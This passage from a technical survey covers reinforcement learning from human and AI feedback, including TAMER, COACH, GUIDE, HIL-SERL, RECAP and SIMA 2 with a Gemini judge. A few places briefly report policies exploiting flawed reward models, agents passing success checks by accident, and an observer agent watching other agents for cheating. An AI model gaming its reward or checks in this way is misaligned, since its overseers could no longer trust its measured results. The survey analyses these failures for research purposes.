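| The value of an action, as in TAMER | With a step size of 0.5, two signals of +1 lower the shelf's prediction from 4 to 2.5 and then 1.75. The table's is still 2 | To put the duck on the table |
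| An advantage, as in COACH | With two actions, separate weights for each and $\alpha = 1$, one signal of +1 raises the shelf's probability from 80% to 86% | To use the shelf more often |

The numbers in this example are invented. A real trainer would notice the endless table routine and start to punish it, but would first have to undo what the agent had learned. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accidentally created such loops.

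They also produced the TAMER failure on purpose. They gave the TurtleBot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it then drove forward because one reward was less than the model had learned to predict.

COACH has the opposite weakness, because it makes an action more likely even when the trainer means +1 as a mediocre grade. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally whether trainers' signals express rewards, advantages or judgements of the policy. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

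Griffith and colleagues proposed another way to interpret feedback in 2013, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agent treats a signal as evidence about which action is right and combines it with what it learns from its own experience. People probably don't stick to any one of these schemes, so an algorithm that works with several is safer than one that needs the trainer to follow a particular one.

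### GUIDE

Most early studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no experience of the tasks or the algorithm. These trainers moved a mouse pointer up and down a scale instead of pressing keys, which gave the agent a number between −1 and 1 at every step.

GUIDE adds this number to the reward from the environment:

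$$
r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}
$$

Unlike TAMER, GUIDE uses a programmed reward as well as human feedback. In its maze tasks, the agent got 10 points for reaching the target and lost 1 for every step. A program could detect when the agent succeeded, and people told it when it was making progress towards the target.

In GUIDE, while the person gives feedback, a second network learns to predict it from the state and action. After 10 minutes the person leaves, and this network provides the feedback for another 10. The network is a reward model much like the one in the Playhouse, but it is trained on feedback from one person watching one agent learn.

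| Task | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | Chooses where to roll the ball and how to curve it | About the same as the other methods |
| Find Treasure | Searches a maze it can only partly see, for up to 15 seconds | Clearly better than reinforcement learning without human feedback |
| Hide-and-Seek | Catches a moving opponent in a maze | Clearly better here too |

In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same algorithm achieved without feedback, and it reached the same success rate in half the time. It also did much better than a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers adapted to continuous movements. That comparison somewhat favors GUIDE, because Deep TAMER learned from the human signals alone.

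The trainers also took six short cognitive tests. The 15 with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. People with faster reflexes also tended to do better at Hide-and-Seek, which is a drawback if it means that an agent's quality depends on how quickly its trainer can click.

### Turning live scores into comparisons

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the recordings from those 50 people to build a better stand-in. They found many cases where the same person gave very different scores to nearly the same behavior at points far apart in training. They attribute this to rising standards, since a trainer may reward any exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the treasure. But lapses of attention could produce the same pattern, and the published plots don't separate the two explanations.

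Their solution resembles DeepMind's comparison of moments within an episode. They took ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, and assumed that the trainer's standard hardly changed in that time. Ten scores make 45 pairs. In each pair, they treated the clip with the higher score as preferred, or called it a tie if the scores differed by less than 5% of the scale. They then trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the pairs.

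They trained one such model per person. In a second version, all 50 models voted on each pair, and a new reward model learned from the share of votes. The agents then trained for 15 minutes in Bowling, or 50 minutes in the mazes, without further human feedback.

| Feedback from | One model per person | Models that vote |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 people with the best test scores | Better than GUIDE on all three tasks | Best on all three tasks |
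| All 50 people | Slightly worse than GUIDE on Find Treasure | Best on all three tasks |

In both mazes, the voting version beat a reward that experts had designed by hand from distances and the area explored. It also beat a single model trained on everyone's feedback together, presumably because one person may give 0.5 where another would give 0.2. But 50 people giving 10 minutes each add up to more than eight hours of feedback for one maze task, far more than the 15 minutes it can take one person to teach an agent.

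### Live and recorded feedback compared

None of these experiments gave people the same task both ways, so the comparison has to rest on what each method demands of them.

**Delay.** Live feedback arrives late, by an amount that depends on the task and the person, whereas Playhouse raters could rewind and click near the right moment. GUIDE shifted all signals by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the mazes, values the researchers chose by trying it themselves. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which a small error in the assumed delays greatly affected performance. Some systems pause the agent at every step to wait for feedback, but that doesn't work for tasks that must run in real time.

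**Fatigue.** Deep TAMER's trainers gave about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes, roughly one a second, while Playhouse raters placed a mark every 21 seconds. Few people could keep up Deep TAMER's pace for long. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trainers gave far less feedback later than at first. They may have been tired or thought the agent no longer needed it, and the agent can't distinguish the two. Recordings are easier to divide among raters, who can stop and come back the next day.

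Some researchers try to get live feedback without asking for it. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes agents that learned from EEG, the brain's electrical activity as measured by sensors on a person's scalp. These agents succeeded more often than agents that got only an occasional programmed reward, and often did nearly as well as agents that got a detailed one. The method depends on how reliably software can decode the brain signals.

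A live trainer may come to expect more as the agent improves. People who rate recordings can see clips from different stages of training in random order, but their ratings may still be inconsistent. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, people rated a fixed set of clips and often gave different ratings to clips with similar programmed scores. Some of these differences may be real preferences that the programmed score leaves out. With recordings, researchers can at least ask a second person to rate the same clips.

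COACH uses each signal when it arrives and then discards it. This suits a trainer whose standards change, but it wastes feedback. Deep TAMER reuses every signal, including those from before the trainer's standards rose. With live training, the agent can also practice only as fast as a person can watch. That is fine for a network with 2,000 weights, but the Playhouse agent needed years of simulated practice. A model trained to give feedback in the person's place, like GUIDE's, removes this limit, but the agent then relies on the model's judgment.

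Recordings also let software choose what people see, whereas a live trainer has to judge whatever the agent is doing. With the group interface in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, experts expressed 87% more preferences in the same time than when they compared pairs.

**Length of the task.** TAMER needs a trainer who can tell at once whether an action will lead to a good result. That is easy with a bowling ball and fairly easy in a 15-second maze. In the earlier example of the box of books, a live trainer may press "bad" when the agent takes a book out, and can't go back and correct the signal. Knox and Stone expected that TAMER might need changes for tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results.

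Live feedback is most useful for short tasks with quick, visible results, especially when the agent should suit one person's preferences. For example, a person can teach a robot how close to come as it approaches, whereas nobody watching a recording would know when that person felt uneasy. Feedback on recordings is better for long tasks, varied instructions and large networks, and when several people need to check the judgements.

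Agents that learn from live feedback also need a competent starting policy. Coroiu and colleagues' review found that robots often had to train in simulation or on synthetic feedback before feedback from real people was much use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to deep networks, first trained the image-processing part without human feedback. It suggests starting from demonstrations where they are available, as DeepMind later did.

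## Human feedback on physical robots

A physical robot can't practise the way the Playhouse agent did. Setter replay and the Standardised Test Suite both begin by restoring a recorded situation exactly, which nobody can do with a real table. After each attempt, a person or a scripted movement has to put the objects back, and they never end up in quite the same place. Practice also happens in real time, and robot researchers usually have only a handful of machines, whereas DeepMind could run thousands of simulated rooms at once. Mistakes can be expensive, since an arm that pushes a drive into a motherboard at the wrong angle may damage the contact pins.

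Robot researchers therefore try to learn as much as they can from every recording. They often use *off-policy* reinforcement learning, which can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, such as those of a much older policy or a person.

People also take over from robots that get into trouble, much as co-pilots did in the Playhouse. A takeover signals that the robot was doing badly and also demonstrates what to do instead, so it is harder to tell what human judgement contributes.

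### Reward sketching

In an early DeepMind project, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues had people watch a video of a robot arm and draw a curve showing how close it was to finishing a given task (*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, 2019). The scale ran from 0 to 1, and the top was only for moments when the task was complete. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

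People agreed well on which moments of an episode were better, but often disagreed about how high to draw the line. The researchers therefore trained the reward model on the order of moments within an episode. If a person's curve $s$ was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model's score $r$ had to be at least 0.1 higher too:

$$
L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(0,\; r(x_{\text{low}}) - r(x_{\text{high}}) + 0.1\big)
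$$

Suppose the curve is at 0.3 when the gripper touches a block and at 0.6 when the block is in the air. If the model scores these frames 0.50 and 0.55, the loss is 0.05. If it scores them 0.50 and 0.60, the loss is zero. Another loss pushed the score above 0.9 for frames the person had drawn as successful and below 0.7 for the rest.

Like DeepMind's later IBT model, this model learns by comparing moments from the same episode. It doesn't need memory, though, because each model covers one task, and a picture of a green block on a red one looks like success regardless of what happened before.

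The finished model then scored every recording in the laboratory's archive, including recordings of other tasks. A recording of a robot trying to stack blocks can help teach lifting, because the robot may have lifted the green block in the process. For stacking, people drew curves for 1,201 episodes, about 3% of the 37,900 in the collection. The policy learned only from the scored archive, without running on the robot during training.

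The researchers tested each policy from ten starting arrangements per column, so ten percentage points probably represent a single attempt.

| Task and training data | Familiar objects | Harder arrangements | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the green object, whole archive | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Lift the green object, lifting episodes only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack green on red, whole archive | 60% | 40% | 40% |
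| Stack green on red, stacking episodes only | 0% | 10% | 0% |

A third policy picked up a cloth in 74% of 50 attempts. These rates are low by current standards, but the archive made a notable difference. Even recordings of an arm moving to random places and opening and closing its gripper helped, especially with new objects.

The archive also included about 600 complete human demonstrations of lifting or stacking, and many other episodes in which an operator took over from a policy partway through. People were therefore responsible for some of the successes the policy learned from. The policy was trained without an imitation loss, so it learned from people's actions only through the rewards those actions received.

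The first reward models gave high scores to some unwanted behaviour, and the policies exploited this. People drew curves for those episodes and the researchers trained again, usually two or three times per task.

In a separate experiment, a person refined the reward model while the robot learned to plug in a USB key. The robot started from 100 demonstrations with curves and exceeded an 80% success rate within eight hours, during which the person drew only about 65 more curves.

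Curves worked better here than in the Playroom, where raters were slow and inconsistent. A robot episode lasted at most 20 seconds, and the rater judged it against one known task. Cabi and colleagues acknowledge that curves would suit some tasks badly, such as walking, where the same movements repeat and there is no steady progress to draw.

### HIL-SERL

HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) relies on human corrections. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to train a separate policy for each task in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

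1. A person controls the arm to produce about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes.
2. A network learns to tell the two apart. This *success classifier* supplies the reward, which is positive when the task looks finished and zero otherwise.
3. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The robot practises. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble, then hands control back.

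Nobody has to judge the robot's attempts during practice, because the labelled images already record people's judgments. The classifier was usually right on more than 95% of test images, but it has to check each attempt many times. If it wrongly classified 1% of unfinished moments as successes, and its errors were independent, it would reward 39% of failed attempts lasting 50 moments. Real errors tend to cluster, so this estimate is too high, but the risk from repeated checks explains why the researchers sometimes collected extra images to correct false positives.

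Corrections and the robot's own attempts train the same learner. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, by making each estimate consistent with the one that follows:

$$
Q(s,a) \approx r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]
$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the current policy would take there. The formula is the same whether a person or the robot chose $a$, so the learner can use both kinds of action. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high $Q$.

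Half of every training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and half from practice data, which also includes the corrections. Human actions therefore strongly influence the robot early on, but it doesn't have to copy them. Because later rewards are discounted, the robot learns to prefer its own method if it finds one that succeeds faster than the person's.

Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task. Early in training, these make the learner overestimate how well things will go.

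The comparison policy in this table used HG-DAgger, in which a person also takes over from the robot but the policy simply imitates the corrections. It had as many episodes as HIL-SERL and roughly as many takeovers.

| Task | HIL-SERL's training time | Imitating corrections | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
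| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of these tasks and on seven others, though 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. It averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation.

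Each policy that achieved these results can do only one short job. Someone who wanted the robot to unplug the USB cable would have to collect new images, train a new classifier and supervise another session.

### RECAP: verdicts on long tasks

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used human feedback to improve a much larger model. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) call their method RECAP, for RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies. RECAP starts with a vision-language-action model that has a language backbone of 4 billion parameters and another 860 million for producing movements. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots and then from demonstrations of the target task.

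After that, the robot tries the task by itself. People watch each episode and judge several aspects of its quality, and the researchers combine these judgments into a single label of success or failure for the whole episode. In some episodes, an expert also takes over to correct mistakes.

The verdict sets the reward at the last step $T$, and every earlier step costs 1:

$$
r_t =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the episode succeeded} \\
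-C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the episode failed} \\
-1 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. RECAP's value function is a separate network that predicts the remaining reward from the camera images and the instruction. The value is minus the number of steps left when an episode is going well, and far lower when failure is likely.

The researchers then look at how the prediction changes over the next 50 steps, which is one second of movement. This gives the estimated advantage of what the robot did:

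$$
A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+49} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)
$$

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps. If it predicts 900 one second later, the advantage is $-50 - 900 + 1000 = 50$, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead grips a part at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 1,400 steps, the advantage is −450.

In this way, one verdict on a long episode can help with *credit assignment*, working out which actions caused the result. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee. The robot may struggle to insert the portafilter because it picked it up badly earlier. If episodes with that grip often end in failure, the value function should drop when the robot takes that grip.

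The value function can also avoid the short-sightedness of Playhouse marks. If taking a book out of the full box usually led to success, the value function would give that step a high value. But it needs many attempts at the same task to learn this, whereas Playhouse setters kept asking for something different.

### Training the policy with advantage labels

RECAP turns the advantage into a label in the model's text input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The model trains to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot is running, the software always supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that had this label in training.

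Bayes' rule shows why this improves the policy. Suppose the robot grips the portafilter straight 30% of the time and at an angle 70% of the time. Straight grips get a positive label in 80% of cases, and angled ones in 20%. Among the positive examples, the share of straight grips is

$$
\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 63\%
$$

Asking for a positive advantage therefore raises straight grips from 30% to 63%. The researchers can strengthen the effect with a setting $\beta$:

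$$
\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}
$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and $I$ is the positive label. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the 63% above, and $\beta = 2$ raises the share of straight grips to 87%. High values of $\beta$ can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so the researchers mainly adjusted the advantage threshold for a positive label. They usually set it so that about 40% of the practice data qualified.

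Corrections skip this test. The software labels every action in a takeover positive, on the assumption that experts correct well.

### What RECAP achieved

Each result below is relative to the same model after it had learned from demonstrations but before it practised.

| Task | Practice episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
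| Assemble, label and stack boxes | About 600 without corrections and 360 with them, in each of two rounds | Twice as many successes per hour |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Successes per hour more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Successes per hour more than doubled, failures about halved |

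The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. On the box task, output fell after the first round and rose sharply after the second, so the results of a single round can be misleading. Amin and colleagues also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and used the box robot in a factory.

How the policy learns from the verdicts also matters. On the T-shirt task, the researchers tried two standard methods on the same data, PPO (which Laidlaw and colleagues had also tried in their building game) and a form of imitation that gives more weight to actions with a high advantage. Both struggled to improve on the starting policy. The weighted imitation succeeded fairly often but was slow.

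In another experiment, the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this training used no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes. The experiment shows that RECAP can remove a specific failure, but it isn't reliable evidence that verdicts alone were enough.

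### Preferences from people and from software

Preference training for VLA models often uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues developed for language models. It needs no separate reward model. Given a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$ in the same situation, the loss is

$$
L = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid o)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid o)}\right)
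$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different utility, which is how much more likely the new policy makes an action than the old policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did, scaled by a constant $\beta$. Training makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one.

The formula works the same whether a person or software chose $a^+$, so the word "preference" in a paper's title doesn't guarantee that people supplied the preferences. GRAPE, a 2024 method for VLA models, gets its rankings largely from software that scores attempts by whether they succeeded and how well they met conditions proposed by a vision-language model. Amin and colleagues nevertheless describe it as using human preferences.

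In *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025), people do supply the signal, but by taking over from the robot. The method trains the model towards the person's corrective actions and away from the actions that led to the takeover. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) groups it with methods that learn from human intervention. A takeover suits this kind of training because it provides a good and a bad action from nearly the same situation, without anyone resetting the table. But it doesn't show exactly when the robot went wrong. With the portafilter, for example, the person might not step in until the insertion, long after the bad grip.

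Neither method asks people to watch two attempts and pick the better one, as Christiano and colleagues did. When some attempts succeed, that would be a poor use of robot time, because people can give two verdicts by judging each attempt separately but only one comparison.

### Robot results in 2026

In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method called RL tokens for movements that need great precision. The large model stays fixed and passes a compact summary of its observations to a small policy, which learns by practising. A few hours of practice made the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times faster, in some cases faster than a person controlling the robot. Threefold was the largest speedup, and it applies to single stages, not whole tasks.

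Other groups have tried to reduce the human help that HIL-SERL needs. They usually measure this help by the intervention rate, which *BEE* (2026) defines as the share of control steps that a person takes over during training. On five tasks with a real arm, *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% less intervention than HIL-SERL and an 8.6% higher average success rate. HIL-SERL must therefore have averaged no more than about 92% on those tasks, so its perfect scores evidently don't carry over to every laboratory and task.

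In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a vision-language model replaced the person who pressed a key to report the robot's success, although people still gave corrections.

Humanoid robots are hard to correct because a person has to control a whole body and two hands at once. *ROVE* (2026) reports that the resulting takeovers are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. A policy that treats them as expert behaviour learns those faults, as would happen under RECAP's rule of labelling every correction positive. ROVE copes with imperfect corrections by using a value function to evaluate them as well as the robot's own behaviour. It outperformed other methods of learning from experience on several difficult tasks.

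### How much of the gain comes from evaluation?

HIL-SERL offers the best evidence, because Luo and colleagues also trained policies without the corrections, without the reward, or without either.

| Training | Insert a memory card | Fit a dashboard panel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% |
| Demonstrations and corrections | 29% | 41% |
| 200 demonstrations, then practice with the reward | 48% | 0% |
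| Demonstrations, corrections and practice with the reward | 100% | 100% |

On the memory card task, corrections alone added 17 points, evaluation alone added 36, and the two together added 88. Each made the other more useful, so the 88 points can't be divided between them. The rows with corrections also used far fewer initial demonstrations, so these differences are approximate.

On the dashboard, training with evaluation alone produced a worse policy than plain imitation. The likely reason is that the robot, like an untrained agent in the Playroom, almost never succeeded, so it had no rewards to learn from. A correction moves the robot to places from which it can succeed.

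Two other tasks used evaluation without corrections, because takeovers were impractical when the robot had to flip an object in a pan or whip a block out of a Jenga tower. With 200 demonstrations of flipping, practice with the reward raised success from 46% to 100%. On Jenga, imitating 50 demonstrations gave 8% success, while 30 demonstrations and practice gave 100%. Both tasks take only moments, and early attempts can succeed by luck, which gives the classifier successes to reward.

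These experiments measure the combined effect of evaluation and practice. The two can't be fully separated, because a robot has to attempt a task before the attempt can be evaluated. Practice without evaluation would not have helped much. As Physical Intelligence points out, a robot that copied all its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes.

RECAP's T-shirt result is the clearest case with a large model, since people gave only verdicts and no corrections. But much of the improvement was in speed, and the pressure to be fast came from the penalty of 1 per step rather than from human judgement. By the second round the robot was already succeeding more than 90% of the time, so 300 verdicts could provide at most about 140 bits of information in total. At that stage, the verdicts probably served mainly to stop the robot from saving time by folding badly.

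The effect of corrections can't be separated from other causes of the larger gains on espresso and varied laundry, because about half of the espresso episodes and two-fifths of the laundry episodes included corrections. More data can produce a similar improvement without any evaluation. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from a partner company, Weave, to the pretraining data of an imitation-only model, people had to intervene half as often per load of laundry.

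Amin and colleagues could test this with their existing espresso recordings. They could train one policy without the corrected stretches and another with every episode labelled a success, then compare both with the full method.

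## AI models as judges and task setters

RECAP needed people to judge every practice episode, and DeepMind's Playhouse reward model learned from more than five million human marks. A pretrained vision-language model, which can already recognise things like ducks and shelves, might judge attempts without any human marks. Researchers can show it the instruction and a video of the attempt, and ask whether the agent succeeded.

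The Playhouse model had to learn what counts as progress from human judgements. With a pretrained judge, researchers instead write their standard into a prompt, and they need only enough human judgements to check that the judge applies it as people would.

Google DeepMind took this approach with SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent). The first version, SIMA 1 (Google DeepMind, 2024), was a single agent that could follow short, direct written instructions in many video games but couldn't reply. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes its successor, a version of Google's general-purpose AI model, Gemini, with extra training in playing games. SIMA 2 sees the screen as a player would and writes its actions as text, which software turns into key presses and mouse movements.

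### Two stages of training before the AI judge

SIMA 2 first learns from recordings of people playing. Some players explored a game freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs as setter and solver, as in the Playhouse, except that the setter watched the game and had no body in it. The pairs' recordings show more reliably which words led to which actions, because the instruction always came before the actions. Gemini Pro, a larger model, added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples so that SIMA 2 could learn to talk about what it was doing.

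Gemini plays these games poorly without such training. Flash-Lite, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 started from, completed 3.2% of the tasks that a program could check, and Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that each consist of a saved game state, an instruction and a verification function that detects success. DeepMind put people into random game states and asked them to look around and suggest tasks. Software found more tasks by running the verification functions on the human recordings. Wherever a player had succeeded at a task, it paired that moment with a nearby game state from which the agent could try it. The researchers then dropped any task that a person couldn't finish within the time limit.

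In the Playhouse, one of SIMA 2's training environments, the software tracks every object's position. Commercial games don't usually provide this information, so DeepMind's test programs check the screen for evidence, such as a pop-up message. For some tasks, the message now has to stay on screen for several seconds, or the agent has to stop acting soon after it finishes. This makes it harder to pass by accident, as an agent could under the Playroom rule that counted a toy as "near" the bed if the agent merely carried it past.

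After these two stages, SIMA 2 succeeded in its training environments about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players. Where no program could check the result, five people independently judged each video. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99% of the time.

### Gemini sets the task and scores the attempt

The third stage, which DeepMind calls self-improvement, is for environments where nobody has recorded demonstrations or written verification programs for training. It uses three models:

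1. One Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The scoring prompt contains a rubric that covers, among other things, whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. To calibrate the prompt, the researchers had people choose the better video in each of a small set of pairs, then adjusted the prompt until Gemini's scores fitted those choices. The paper doesn't give the size of this set or how often the final scores agreed with people's choices.

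A score out of 100 can give the agent more information than a yes/no verdict. It would carry up to 6.7 bits instead of 1 if every score from 0 to 100 were equally likely, and in practice it can at least separate a near miss from an attempt that made no progress. But each attempt gets only one score, so the agent doesn't learn which moment earned it, whereas in the Playhouse it learned this from the changes in utility.

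Gemini can also adapt its tasks to the agent, an advantage over the learned setters that DeepMind tried in the Playhouse. If the researchers give it the agent's latest results, it can set more tasks of the kind the agent fails. The paper doesn't report how many of Gemini's tasks were possible.

### Results in ASKA and Genie 3

DeepMind tested self-improvement in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. The game came out in 2024, so Gemini's training data presumably contained less about it than about older games. People who had never played ASKA completed about 32% of a sample of 25 tasks on their first attempts, and SIMA 2 was already approaching this level before self-improvement began.

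The first experiment left out the task setter and used a fixed set of tasks, such as picking up sticks, putting out the campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. SIMA 2 initially scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them and averaged higher than people who had played the game for hours.

These scores came from the same Gemini judge that had provided the rewards, so they have the same weakness as the rising reward of the BC+RL agent in the Playhouse. The comparison with people is particularly doubtful because SIMA 2 had trained for several rounds on this judge's scores and the human players had not. The rubric also takes points off for unnecessary actions, so a person who looks around on the way to the campfire may lose points for something that doesn't matter.

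The second experiment is better evidence because its outcome didn't depend on Gemini's opinion. The task setter chose tasks that would help the agent advance in the game and gave it extra practice with the crafting menu, which SIMA 2 had found difficult. A person then instructed the trained agent through the early stages of ASKA. It got much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2, and within an hour it built a shelter, which the game allows only with the right materials. The result is still more a demonstration than a measurement, because the paper reports how far the agent got but not how reliably it could do so.

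DeepMind also tried the method in worlds produced by Genie 3, a model that generates video of a place and responds to the player's controls. These worlds have no list of objects and positions for a program to check, so only people and AI models can judge whether a task was done. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, with tasks like finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its score rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also rose on most of the test tasks, which were set in natural landscapes where the agent hadn't practised. This suggests that it learned something general about finding its way around, although Gemini again did the scoring.

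Neither experiment shows how much of the improvement came from Gemini's scores. The researchers could have tested whether the scores helped by training another agent on the same attempts with random scores. They could also have trained an agent on attempts scored by people, to see whether Gemini was as good a judge as a person.

People did a lot of the work on SIMA 2 even so:

| Part of the project | Who set the tasks | Who judged |
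|---|---|---|
| Learning from recordings | Mostly people | Nobody, since the agent imitated the players |
| Reinforcement learning | People, with more found by software in their recordings | Verification programs |
| Self-improvement | Gemini, or people for the fixed set | Gemini, with a prompt calibrated on human comparisons |
| Testing in the training environments | Researchers | Programs, or five people per video |

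### After SIMA 2

SIMA 2 still seems to be the latest version. Moufarek and Bolton's *From Atari to EVE Online* (August 2026) describes it as DeepMind's current agent. The paper also outlines a research partnership that DeepMind announced earlier that year with the makers of *EVE Online*, a space game that thousands of people play in one shared universe. The research will start in an offline copy of the game, where agents may have to plan over weeks or months. Such long tasks would be a hard test for an AI judge, which so far has had to score only short videos.

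Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a new world generator in October 2026. The page mentions training agents like SIMA as a future use, but also lists problems that would affect a judge. Objects can change or drift as the simulation runs, and a session lasts only a few minutes. If a red mushroom disappears while the agent is looking away, the agent may get a low score for the generator's mistake.

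Another Google DeepMind project used an AI model to supervise agents. According to 24sata's *AI podvig*, a Croatian news report, four agents running on the Gemini 4 Argon model defeated the final boss in *Minecraft* after just over 27 hours, while a fifth agent watched them to prevent cheating. The game shows whether the boss is dead, so the observer only had to check how the agents killed it, not whether they had.

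### Learning a reward from a model's preferences

A large model can watch and judge every attempt itself, or it can provide training data for a smaller reward model, as people did for Christiano and colleagues.

Earlier methods didn't ask the model anything. They used models like CLIP, which turn images and sentences into vectors, and took the similarity between the two as the reward:

$$
r_t = \frac{\langle F_L(l),\, F_I(o_t)\rangle}{\lVert F_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert F_I(o_t)\rVert}
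$$

Here $F_L(l)$ is the vector for the instruction and $F_I(o_t)$ is the vector for the current image. The reward is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Preference VLM* (2025) reports that this reward is often too coarse for handling objects. It should have risen during a recording of an expert as the task neared completion, but it only partly followed the expert's progress. Images of a gripper just above a block and a gripper holding it look much alike, so their vectors are probably similar too.

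*RL-VLM-F* (2024) instead has the model compare two images:

1. The agent practises, and software saves images of what happens.
2. The software shows a vision-language model two of these images with the goal, and asks it to describe how well each one achieves it.
3. In a second prompt, the software gives the model its own description and asks only which image is better.
4. A reward network trains on these preferences.
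5. The agent trains on the network's rewards with an off-policy algorithm, and the cycle repeats with new images.

Asking for the description first lets the model work through the details before it chooses. The large model answers only a limited number of questions because the small network then supplies the reward at every step of practice.

RL-VLM-F depends on a single image being enough to judge how well the robot did. A picture of a cup on a table shows that the cup is in the right place, but not whether the robot put it down gently or dropped it. People who compare short clips can see the difference. The method also suits a fixed goal better than a Playhouse episode, in which the setter keeps asking for new things.

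A model can also rank several images at once. Katkuri (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained reward networks on such rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. The probability of ranking A first, B second and C third is

$$
P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)} + e^{U(B)} + e^{U(C)}} \times \frac{e^{U(B)}}{e^{U(B)} + e^{U(C)}}
$$

The first fraction is the chance of picking A from all three, and the second is the chance of picking B from the two that remain. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, this ranking has a probability of 49%, compared with 17% if the order were random. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained on the rankings performed about as well as those trained with RL-VLM-F and other methods based on comparisons, so ranking is a workable alternative.

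### How well AI judges agree with labels

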